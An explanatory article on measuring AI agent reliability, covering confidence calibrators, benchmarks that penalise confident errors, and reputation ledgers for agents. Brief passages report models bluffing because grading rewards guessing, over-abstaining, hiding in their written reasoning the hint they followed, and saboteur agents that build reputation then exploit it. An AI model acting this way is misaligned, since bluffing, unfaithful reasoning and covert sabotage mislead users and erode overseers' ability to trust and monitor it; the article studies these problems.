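A calibrator trained on SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA itself, with an AUROC of 0.732 against 0.729. Both benchmarks ask for facts that the agent has to look up. The same calibrator did badly on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, with an ECE of 0.304 instead of 0.102 and an AUROC of 0.629 instead of 0.706.

When the calibrator was trained on MMLU-Pro and applied to HLE, its ECE was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for direct training on HLE, but its AUROC was almost the same (0.645 compared with 0.644). It ranked the runs equally well and got only the scale wrong, presumably because it had learned from much easier questions. An operator could correct the scale with some checked outcomes from the new domain. That wouldn't be enough on GPQA, where the ranking also got worse.

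Zhang, Xiong and Wu also trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and applied it to GAIA. Its ECE was lower than that of a calibrator trained on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), which they present as a step towards a universal reliability layer. But the GAIA-trained calibrator had a better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245) and AUROC (0.686 against 0.647), even with at most 165 runs and about five features. A modest local record therefore seems more useful than a large one from elsewhere, at least for choosing what to check.

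*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) independently tested HTC on three small open-weight models doing Bash, SQL and Python tasks. HTC had a higher AUROC than an overall token-probability score in all nine combinations of model and task type, averaging about 0.70 against 0.55. The idea therefore holds up outside Salesforce, though an AUROC of 0.70 still leaves many failures ranked above successes.

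### Last step, average or minimum

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, also from Salesforce, uses stated confidence instead of token probabilities. At every step the agent rates its confidence as a number and gives a reason for any doubt. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues summarise the run by the last number, the average or the minimum. They use the minimum on the principle that a run is only as reliable as its weakest step. Their appendix also gives a product rule, which multiplies the numbers together.

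Say the agent with the crashing service states 0.95, 0.50, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95. The 0.50 belongs to the guess about the timeout.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | fifth value | 0.95 |
| Average | 4.25 / 5 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | second value | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 | 0.39 |

Only the last step's confidence passes the earlier 90% threshold for accepting work unchecked. The guess pulls the average below the threshold only because the run is short. In a 20-step run with one step at 0.50 and the rest at 0.95, the average would be 0.93 and the user would skip the check. The product can instead be too low in a long run, because 20 steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.36 even if nothing went wrong.

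The right way to summarize the confidence scores from a run depends on what each score estimates. If each is the chance that one step is correct, and the task succeeds only when every step is correct, multiplying them makes sense. If each is the chance that the whole task will succeed given everything so far, the last score already reflects the earlier doubts, and multiplying would count them repeatedly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* argues for asking about the whole task, because a long task has many valid routes and it is often unclear what would make a single step "correct".

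Zhang, Choubey and colleagues compared the summaries on simulated household chores (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop), with 140 tasks each. For an ordinary agent the results were:

| Benchmark | Summary | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | last step | 0.306 | 0.913 |
| ALFWorld | average | 0.286 | 0.783 |
| ALFWorld | minimum | 0.255 | 0.667 |
| WebShop | last step | 0.335 | 0.863 |
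| WebShop | average | 0.342 | 0.758 |
| WebShop | minimum | 0.329 | 0.608 |

They ran seven versions of the agent on the two benchmarks. The last step ranked the runs best in all 14 cases, while the minimum had the lowest ECE in nine. Because the minimum is always the lowest of the three numbers, it makes an overconfident agent look better calibrated whether or not it identifies the bad runs. The bug-hunting instruction for GPT-5.2-Codex has the same effect. An operator who has checked the outcomes of past runs would do better to take the last step and use those outcomes to correct its scale.

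Those AUROCs are far above the near-chance figures for coding agents' estimates of their own success, probably because the tasks differ. A wrong patch can look as finished as a correct one, but an agent told to put an apple in the fridge can see whether the apple is there, and many failed runs on such tasks hit the 50-step limit with the job undone.

### Why early doubt predicts so little

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against estimating confidence from the whole run. Five open-weight models stated their confidence at every step of long web-research tasks and hard exam questions. Once the run was complete, the final statement had an average AUROC of 0.85, and no average, minimum or other summary over time did better. Halfway through the run, no signal exceeded 0.60 on average, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete.

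Their explanation is that agents change direction. In one run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its stated confidence fell from 70% to 65%, 60% and 55% as it tried different searches, then rose to 85%, 90% and 95% after it found Francis L. Bartels, the right answer. Taking the minimum would have scored this run at 55% because of searches the agent had already abandoned. The crashing-service agent, by contrast, never returned to its guess. A low number in the middle of a run may reflect an unresolved doubt or a dead end that the agent sensibly left, and you can't tell which from the number alone.

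Zhang, Xiong and Wu prove that seeing the whole run cannot hurt the best possible predictor, one that knows the true probabilities. A calibrator fitted to a few hundred runs may still gain nothing. Li and colleagues combined stated confidence with four token-probability measures, and no combination beat stated confidence alone at any point in the run. This doesn't refute HTC, which uses many more features, including the shape of confidence within each step.

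Li and colleagues' results give HTC a higher baseline to beat. In the Salesforce tests on HLE, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.614 and HTC-Reduced had 0.644. On a text-only sample from the same exam, the confidence that Li and colleagues' models stated at the last step had AUROCs between 0.744 and 0.862. The comparison is rough because the models and the way of asking both differ. Still, anyone considering HTC should first check whether the agent's own final confidence number already does better.

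### Reading the written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, so confidence can be estimated with less effort by reading that reasoning for hedges, gaps and missing evidence. Parts of this are easy to automate. Li and colleagues used 24 text patterns, such as "let me try a different approach", to find changes of direction. When checked against human readers on 200 runs, the patterns were almost always correct when they matched, and they found 76% of the changes. Stated confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome before the last change of direction (below 0.15), but five steps after it the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

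Checking whether later evidence settled each doubt or assumption would work better than counting hedges. The Bartels run was full of doubt early on and succeeded, while the agent with the crashing service might never have written "I assume". For the timeout, the evaluator would look for a tool result that connects the setting to the crashes. If the log contains only the edit and the restart, the diagnosis is still a guess, however the agent worded it. Because this check relies on what the tools returned, it works even when the agent's account of its reasoning is wrong.

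The account can be wrong. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. A common test is to put a hint in the question and see whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Using this test, Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually left the hint out. That model is old now, but the reasoning of newer ones may not be easier to read. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is less monitorable, meaning that people overseeing the model can learn less from it.

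An agent can also lose a justified doubt by writing out its reasoning. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, a low confidence score triggered a round of reflection in which the agent addressed the concern it had stated. Together with a memory of earlier doubts, this raised the success rate on household chores from 63.6% to 74.3%. Of the 140 tasks, about 20 changed from failure to success and 5 from success to failure. But confidence often rose more on failed tasks than on successful ones. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation", in which the agent starts out unsure, writes a plausible but wrong explanation and ends up confident. An operator's log should include the scores from both before and after reflection, because the earlier one better reflects the agent's doubt.

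Written reasoning is good evidence only when the agent admits a problem in it. An evaluator can lower a confidence estimate because the agent wrote that it never ran the tests, but shouldn't raise one because the reasoning reads well.

### What an outside evaluator can obtain

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts methods by whether they need access to the model's text only, its token probabilities, or its internal states. Mammen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states as it chose each action. The better of their two methods beat HTC in all nine combinations of model and task. One of the two, which averages the internal states over the run, had a mean AUROC of about 0.76, compared with HTC's 0.70. The internal states apparently contain information about failure that token probabilities miss, but reading them requires the model's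 weights, which most commercial providers don't release.

Methods that use token probabilities only work if the provider exposes them. Zhang, Xiong and Wu could use HTC with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o because OpenAI exposed token probabilities, but not with Claude, because Anthropic didn't. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues chose stated confidence partly for this reason. They also argue that token probabilities measure the wrong thing, since a model can give the next word in a sentence a high probability while having low confidence that the sentence is true.

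Repeated runs are a substitute that needs only text. If eight attempts at the same question give the same answer, that is some evidence that the answer is right. In Li and colleagues' tests on two models, agreement between eight runs was generally a little worse at ranking answers than the final stated confidence, except on HLE, where one measure of agreement did better. Mao puts the usual number of samples at 5 to 10, with the compute needed rising in proportion. Repetition also suits only work that the operator can discard, because an agent whose task includes sending an email would send it again on every run.

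That leaves an outside evaluator with stated confidence, repeated runs where they are affordable, and the log of tool calls and results. The log deserves the most weight in judging whether a claim has support, because the agent can't improve it by sounding sure. Stated confidence deserves weight only in domains where checked outcomes show that it tends to be higher when the agent's work is better. A trust score that compares agents from different providers can't depend on token probabilities, because some of the agents would have no score. HTC makes more sense for an operator running an open-weight model, who can see every token probability. That operator can also read the model's internal states, which did better in the only direct comparison.

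## Tests that penalise confident errors, subject by subject

An agent that answers "I don't know" tells its user what to check without giving a numerical confidence level. Most tests of language models don't reward this. A typical benchmark awards one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing.

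Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading is a large part of why models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. They compare the models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing, and show that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this grading and gave no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, which grades software patches.

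In their follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show the effect on real models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. They also tested a simple safeguard on four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. This reduced both errors and correct answers, so a developer who selects by accuracy would leave the safeguard out.

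### Confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to print a confidence target $t$ with each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

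which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A target of 0.75 gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a target of 0.9 gives 0.9/0.1 = 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the first of these as 2.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t$ = 0.5) | Penalty 3 ($t$ = 0.75) | Penalty 9 ($t$ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
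| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

A model does better to abstain when its expected score for answering is negative. If it is 80% sure, it should therefore answer when the confidence target is 0.75 and abstain when the target is 0.9.

Several national exams penalise wrong answers or have done so in the past. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty openly, because a model can't otherwise match its caution to the penalty. They also say mainstream benchmarks should adopt such penalties, since a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh all the others. They found that GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini when the prompt gave the scoring rules.

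An operator can calculate the right penalty from the time a check takes, $c$, and the time a missed error loses, $L$. In the running example, these are 10 and 100 minutes. Compared with checking, accepting a right answer saves 10 minutes and accepting a wrong one loses 90, which is 9 times as much. The penalty is therefore 9, which corresponds to $t$ = 0.9, the same 90% threshold as before. In general, the penalty is $L/c - 1$. For the database deletion that could lose 10,000 minutes, it is 999.

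The size of the penalty matters a lot for the four imaginary agents introduced at the start, each right on 80 of 100 tasks. Suppose each agent abstains whenever its stated confidence is below the target.

| Agent | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (95% on everything) | 80 | 60 | 20 | −100 |
| B (calibrated, 95% or 57.5%) | 80 | 60 | 48 | 30 |
| C (80% on everything) | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
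| D (same ranking as B, inflated to 99% or 92%) | 80 | 60 | 20 | −100 |

A penalty of 1 doesn't separate the agents, because none of them states a confidence below 50%. At a penalty of 9, Agent B abstains on its 40 doubtful tasks and keeps a positive score, Agent C abstains on everything, and Agents A and D answer everything and lose many points. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues suggest testing a model at several confidence targets. They use the term "behavioural calibration" to mean that a model gives the most useful answer it can at each target and abstains when its confidence is too low.

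The table also shows a weakness in the incentive argument. A penalty can stop a model from guessing when it is unsure, but it can't correct the model's overconfidence. Agent A follows the instructions perfectly and still loses 100 points because its confidence is wrong. The models offered Barkan and colleagues' $1 contracts, in effect a test with a stated penalty of 1, had the same problem.

### AA-Omniscience

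Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs the best-known test with a penalty of 1. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous ones. Models answer without tools or documents, and are instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The instructions don't include the size of the penalty, so a model can't work out that it should answer whenever its confidence is above 50%.

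One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The grader, another language model, counts "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as wrong. With $C$ correct and $W$ wrong answers to $N$ questions, the score is

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{C - W}{N}.$$

Partial answers and abstentions count as zero. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, $W/(N-C)$, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. It is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

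Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy and kept 3,000. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page dates it to October 2026. Most models score lower on it than on the original. In the table, the shares of wrong answers, most of the net scores for 2025, and Gemini's share of right answers are calculated from the published figures.

| Version | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
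|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | about 0 |
| 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

In 2025, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy among 36 models but had a lower net score than Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered fewer than half as many questions correctly. In the 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 is first on accuracy and third on net score, behind Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. When Fable 5.1 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 69% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

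Which of the two models is better depends on the penalty for errors. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the same answers would give Fable 5.1 a score of 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. At 9 points, the scores would be −130 and about 17. Fable 5.1 leads only if the penalty for an error is less than about half of what a correct answer earns. These figures rescore existing answers and are not forecasts, since a model told that the penalty was 9 might abstain more. Artificial Analysis' penalty of 1 corresponds to a missed error being only twice as bad as having to check an answer, which is lenient for most work that operators would give an agent.

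### Differences between domains

No model was the most reliable in every domain. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. Someone using the overall ranking to choose a model for engineering questions would have missed a fairly good one, and someone who relied on Grok 4 Fast for engineering would have been wrong to assume it was as good in other subjects.

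Ranks don't show how many points separate the models, and some of the differences will be due to chance. Each of the six domains has about 1,000 questions on average, so a model's domain score has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. Models close together in the middle of the table could easily swap places.

Theory also gives reason to expect real differences between subjects. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that after its first stage of training, a model's hallucination rate will be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, whereas it will rarely get a country's capital wrong. Later training can reduce these errors, but a subject full of facts that appear only once, such as the details of minor court cases, starts out with a higher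 error rate than one whose facts recur.

This supports keeping a separate trust record for each domain, as in the earlier example of an agent that was good at bug fixes and bad at database migrations. Each record should include the rates of right and wrong answers as well as the net score, because a model with 30% right and 20% wrong has the same net score as one with 50% right and 40% wrong. A low score in law may mean that the model lacks legal knowledge or that it guesses confidently instead of declining to answer. Missing knowledge calls for a better source of legal information, and confident guessing calls for more checking.

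Keeping a separate record for each subject leaves fewer observations in each. Jackson and colleagues published 600 of their questions, about 100 per domain, and warn against using them for domain results. At that size the margin of error is about 17 points. An operator with 300 checked outcomes has the same problem. If the overall success rate is 80%, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 75% to 84%. If those outcomes are split evenly across six domains, with 80% success in each, the interval for each domain is roughly 67% to 89%. An agent whose autonomy depends on the lower end would lose about 8 points with no change in its performance.

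Artificial Analysis breaks its software engineering scores down by programming language, but few operators will have enough checked outcomes to divide their work that finely. Splitting a domain makes sense when success rates in its parts differ by more than chance would explain, or when errors in one part are far more serious. Until either is true, a rarely used domain can share a broader record, provided the operator checks more of the work in that domain.

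### Overusing "I don't know"

In 2025, a model that refused every question would have had a net score of 0 and placed fourth of the 36 models. The most reluctant model attempted 42% of the questions. In 2026 a score of 0 would be far behind the leaders, but a model can still easily lower its hallucination rate by abstaining. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest, at 4%. It is outside the top three on net score, so it can have answered at most about half of the questions correctly.

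Jackson and colleagues suggest halving the penalty as a possible fix. A model that answered everything and was right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0. Artificial Analysis has since taken a different approach in its overall Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and 1 minus the hallucination rate for another 5%. A model that refused everything would earn 5 of those 15 points, and one that answered everything would still have to be right more than half the time to beat it.

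No formula can set the penalty, because it depends on how bad someone thinks an error is compared with a missing answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that this varies with context, and note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit. The scheme also treats all errors within a test as equally bad. For a trust score, an operator can avoid part of the difficulty by logging right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately and applying the penalty only when deciding what to check. An agent that abstains on 37% of its tasks may be a good choice where errors do serious harm, but a poor one where a person would have to do all the work it turned down.

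### From short questions to long tasks

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall, but an agent can often look things up. Jackson and colleagues argue that recall still matters to agents, because a model has to understand a term before it can search for it well. Kalai and colleagues add that a model with search is still rewarded for guessing when the search finds nothing. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't show that a model which abstains on an obscure legal question will also admit that it skipped a file, or doubt a faulty patch. The finding that agents are heavily overconfident on long coding tasks has to come from tests on such tasks.

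Long tasks also make it less clear what abstaining means. An agent may be unsure about one step in fifty, and by the time it stops it may already have changed something. It could do the part it is sure of, flag the rest and ask for help. This is usually more useful than finishing or refusing, but a score with only three outcomes can't record it.

Some agent tests now give no credit if the agent makes particular errors. In the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. AutomationBench-AA, which tests office workflows, gives no credit if the agent breaks a rule such as leaving certain records alone. These rules penalise carelessness in an agent that would otherwise succeed. But the score can't go below zero, so an agent that expects to fail loses nothing by bluffing. AA-Briefcase,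 a test based on long business projects, does let the agent give up on a task and state a reason, but only if the task is impossible. The instructions tell the agent not to use this option "to escape difficulty".

A good AA-Omniscience score in a domain gives an operator reason to expect fewer invented facts there. The score shouldn't count as a checked outcome in the agent's trust record, because the agent didn't earn it by doing the operator's work.

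### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Scoring rules can also guide a model's training. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that receive higher rewards. The model answers a question and then states its confidence as a number. Its reward depends on that number and on whether the answer was right.

Training a model by example to state its confidence would require the true probability that each answer is right, which nobody can observe. *Rewarding Doubt* avoids this problem by using a reward that depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer was right. Any proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives the model an incentive to report the probability it believes.

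This training addresses Agent A's inaccurate confidence, which penalties leave unchanged. It also provides more information than a confidence target, which shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below $t$. Each operator can apply its own threshold to a calibrated number. The training concerns confidence in an answer the model has already given, so it does not replace teaching the model to get more answers right.

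Calibration learned in this way may not carry over to new domains. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate confidence most, but only on the questions used in training. A model could learn which kinds of trivia it tends to get wrong without learning anything about its mistakes in contract law. HTC carried over poorly from factual questions to graduate-level science, but it is a small statistical model applied from outside the language model, so this result is only a rough guide to what happens when the language model itself is retrained.

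An operator can test the transfer directly by comparing stated confidence with checked outcomes in the new domain. At a success rate of around 80%, 50 outcomes give a margin of error of about 11 points, which is small enough to detect a confidence gap of 15 points but not one of 5.

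## Reputation ledgers that count outcomes and forget old ones

An operator who has checked an agent's outcomes still needs a rule for turning them into a score. Dividing successes by the total would rank an agent with one success in one task above an agent with 90 successes in 100. Online marketplaces had the same problem with new sellers. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a solution that several recent systems for AI agents still use. It keeps a count of good and bad results for each participant and computes a score that becomes more certain as results accumulate.

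### The Beta model

Suppose an agent has a fixed but unknown success rate $\theta$. Before any results come in, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each success multiplies the plausibility of a rate by $\theta$, and each failure multiplies it by $1-\theta$. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the plausibility is proportional to $\theta^r(1-\theta)^s$. This is a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha = r+1$ and $\beta = s+1$, and the score is its mean:

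$$\text{score} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

The starting values $\alpha = \beta = 1$ are the prior. They work like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so an unknown agent has a score of 0.5.

An agent with 90 successes and 10 failures scores 91/102, or 0.892, and the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 83% to 94%. An agent with 9 successes and 1 failure scores 0.833, with a wider interval of 59% to 98%. A newcomer with a single success scores 0.667, so it no longer outranks the agent with the long record.

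### Forgetting by the result and by the clock

The model assumes that the success rate never changes. Jøsang and Ismail relax this assumption with a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new result, the system multiplies the old $r$ and $s$ by $\lambda$, so a result from $n$ steps ago has weight $\lambda^n$. In their example, an agent has 25 successes followed by 25 failures. After the first five failures, its score is 0.81 without forgetting, 0.56 with $\lambda = 0.9$ and 0.29 with $\lambda = 0.7$.

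Faster forgetting makes the score less certain, however good the agent is. The total weight of the evidence cannot exceed $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 10 results when the factor $\lambda$ is 0.9. A flawless agent can then score at most 11/12, or 0.917. With a factor of 0.7, the maximum is 0.81, so even a flawless agent could not reach the 90% threshold for unchecked work in the running example.

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, prove this limit on certainty. (Their text puts it at eight results for a factor of 0.9, but their formula gives ten.) They also explain that if an agent's success rate is constant, discounting the past only throws away good evidence. If the agent switches between hidden states, such as a reliable one and an unreliable one, forgetting can improve the prediction, and how well it works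 depends heavily on how long the states last. They discuss a suggestion to set $\lambda$ to $1 - 1/m$, where $m$ is roughly the number of results over which behaviour should stay stable, but point out that nobody has provided a way to estimate $m$.

Jøsang and Ismail's factor discounts a result according to how many results came after it, so an agent that sits idle for six months keeps its score. To discount by elapsed time instead, an operator can choose a half-life $h$ and give evidence of age $t$ the weight $d = 2^{-t/h}$. The operator can apply this weight only to the counts, which leaves the prior unchanged and gives $\alpha = 1 + dr$ and $\beta = 1 + ds$, or to the prior as well, which gives $\alpha = d(r+1)$ and $\beta = d(s+1)$. After four half-lives $d$ is 1/16, and the two methods give the following results for the agent with 90 successes and 10 failures.

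| Ledger | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 91 | 11 | 0.892 | 83% to 94% |
| Counts fade toward the prior | 6.63 | 1.63 | 0.803 | 49% to 98% |
| Both parameters shrink | 5.69 | 0.69 | 0.892 | 58% to nearly 100% |

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) uses the second version in a protocol for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. The paper describes this version as equivalent to discounting old evidence, but it also discounts the prior. As a result, after an absence of ten half-lives, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to only about 0.1, and one new failure would take the score from 0.89 to 0.08.

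Glicko, the chess rating system that the statistician Mark Glickman designed in the 1990s, avoids this problem. Each player has a rating and a rating deviation (RD), which measures how uncertain the rating is. If the player misses $t$ rating periods, the rating stays where it was and the deviation grows to

$$RD' = \min\left(\sqrt{RD^2 + c^2t},\ 350\right),$$

where $c$ sets the speed and 350 is the deviation of a newcomer. With an illustrative $c$ of 20, a player rated 1,700 with a deviation of 50 who misses 25 periods is still rated 1,700, but the 95% interval widens from about ±98 points to ±219. The next games then move the rating further than usual. Because of the ceiling, a long-absent player is never more uncertain than a complete newcomer. An operator could add a similar limit to Johnson's rule by stopping the shrinkage when $\alpha + \beta$ reaches 2. One new failure would then take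 the score from 0.89 to 0.59.

### The case for each version

The right version depends on whether the agent or its work has probably changed during the period without results. If the provider may have replaced the model, for example, the best guess should move toward the average for agents of that kind. Fading toward the prior does this, but a prior of (1,1) sets that average at 50% success. An operator whose agents succeed at 80% of such tasks could start from 8 imaginary successes and 2 imaginary failures, so that old records fade toward 0.80.

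Fading also improves the scores of bad agents. An agent with 10 successes and 90 failures starts at 0.11 and rises to 0.20 after four half-lives without doing anything. Fading is usually defended because it makes participants keep earning their reputation, so nobody can store one up and exploit it years later. That incentive is reasonable for a shopkeeper, but an AI agent that waits for its operator to assign tasks cannot control whether fresh evidence arrives.

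The two versions differ less if the operator sets autonomy by the lower end of the interval. Both reduce the weight of the evidence, which lowers that end from 83% to 49% in one version and 58% in the other.

But growing uncertainty matters only if some decision depends on it. Johnson wants agents to have to keep participating to keep their influence. Yet the formulas for voting weight and privileges use the mean, not the shrinking total, so under them an idle agent's vote doesn't lose weight as its record ages. In simulations with 100 agents, weighting votes by reputation improved the precision of the group's decisions by 3.2 points under moderate adversity and 6.9 under stress. These gains are not evidence about decay, because Johnson used a single decay rate, with a half-life of about 69 rounds, and leaves comparing rates to future work.

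*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between having a trust score and using it. Language-model agents negotiated repeatedly in groups of five, and some groups included a saboteur that secretly tried to make the talks fail. Agents that kept Beta scores with a forgetting factor reliably identified the saboteur. Across the methods tested, trust scores raised the agreement rate by up to 23 points, but only when the agents had explicit guidance on how to use them.

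### Cairn: a three-day half-life

Cairn is a shared reputation service in which agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and submit a rating afterwards. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn's scoring rule, which fades old ratings toward the (1,1) prior with a half-life of three days. Each rating has a score between 0 and 1 and a weight, which is 1 if the rater used what it rated and 0.5 if it only inspected it.

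Cairn then makes a second allowance for thin evidence. With $\mu$ for the Beta mean and $n$ for the total weight of the evidence after fading, it computes a confidence $c$ and a composite score:

$$c = \frac{n}{n+3}, \qquad \text{composite} = c\,\mu + (1-c)\,\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This confidence applies to the rating, not to how sure the rated agent sounds. It limits the damage a single dishonest rater can do. If a new agent receives one completely negative rating, $\mu$ falls to 1/3, but $c$ is only 1/4, so the composite drops only from 0.5 to 0.458.

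The drawback is that ratings lose weight quickly. Suppose the agent with 90 successes and 10 failures receives all 100 ratings on one day. Its composite is 0.88 at first and 0.70 after 12 days without new ratings. After about 19 days its confidence falls below 0.3, and Cairn leaves it out of its recommendations. The live service held 933 ratings for 218 tools and data sources, or about four each. Confidence based on four simultaneous ratings at full weight would fall below 0.3 in about five days. A short half-life may suit a web service that can break overnight, but Chard and colleagues don't compare it with longer ones.

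The scoring rule was tested on simulated agents, some of which always answered wrongly. How well it detected them depended mostly on how the other agents chose whom to use. F1, which combines the share of bad agents caught with the share of flags that are right, was 1.00 (the maximum) when agents chose at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to trust. It fell to 0.07 when they used only agents above a fixed trust threshold, because low scorers got no more work and so no more ratings. The harm is smaller than one might expect from such a low F1, since nobody is relying on the excluded agents. But the operator can no longer tell a bad agent from an untested one, and this matters because a threshold is the most obvious way to use a trust score.

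In simulations, dishonest ratings did little harm to Cairn until the dishonest agents approached half the population, and then it failed abruptly. This held both for agents that gave every peer the lowest rating and for agents that praised their own clique and condemned everyone else.

In the camouflage test, which bears most directly on forgetting, agents answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly. Cairn flagged 95% of them within the simulated period and the rest in longer runs. A flagged agent got little work, so its bad ratings faded and its score drifted back toward 0.5. Other agents then tried it again, and Cairn flagged it again. Each cycle causes a few more failures. A rule that kept the mean would leave the agent flagged, even after its developer had fixed it. An occasional test task, with a known answer and nothing at stake, would show whether the agent still answers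 wrongly and do less harm than either rule.

In the simulation, every answer was clearly right or wrong. In practice, Cairn's automatic ratings are unverified judgments by a small language model that reads an excerpt of what a tool returned. When two judge models rated the same comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, their scores correlated at 0.85 and differed most on mixed cases. The site's own measure of popularity had almost no correlation (0.02) with the first judge's ratings of the agents.

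### MiniRep's comparison of rules

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several reputation rules by having each choose a final answer from the proposals of ten agents. The rules included the Beta system, EigenTrust (which weights each rating by the rater's reputation), TrueSkill (a rating system from online gaming) and Babylon (a composite score from an open-source project). Without an attack, a plain majority vote beat all four of these rules on three of four measures. When three of the ten agents were malicious, the Beta system was the best of the existing methods on three of the four measures, averaging 54.4% on hard mathematics problems.

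MiniRep, the paper's own method, reached 62.0% there. It keeps separate records of long-term and short-term quality, reacts quickly to recent bad behaviour, and inspects each new proposal before counting it. In two of the attacks, the malicious agents first built up a reputation and then exploited it. On programming tasks under these two attacks, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of eight conditions and tied in two, but its winning margins were only 1 to 3 points on 100 tasks. Because the methods differ in much more than how they forget, the comparison can't show how much the separate short-term record contributed. It does suggest that inspecting the current work is a useful supplement to any history, since an agent with a perfect record can still submit a wrong answer.

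### ERC-8004: a public registry

Cairn's designers run the service and issue the keys that raters need. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, opens the ledger to almost anyone. People from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google wrote the standard, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. It defines separate registries for agents' identities, feedback from their clients and independent checks of their work. *AgentValve* (2026) dates the live version to January 2026.

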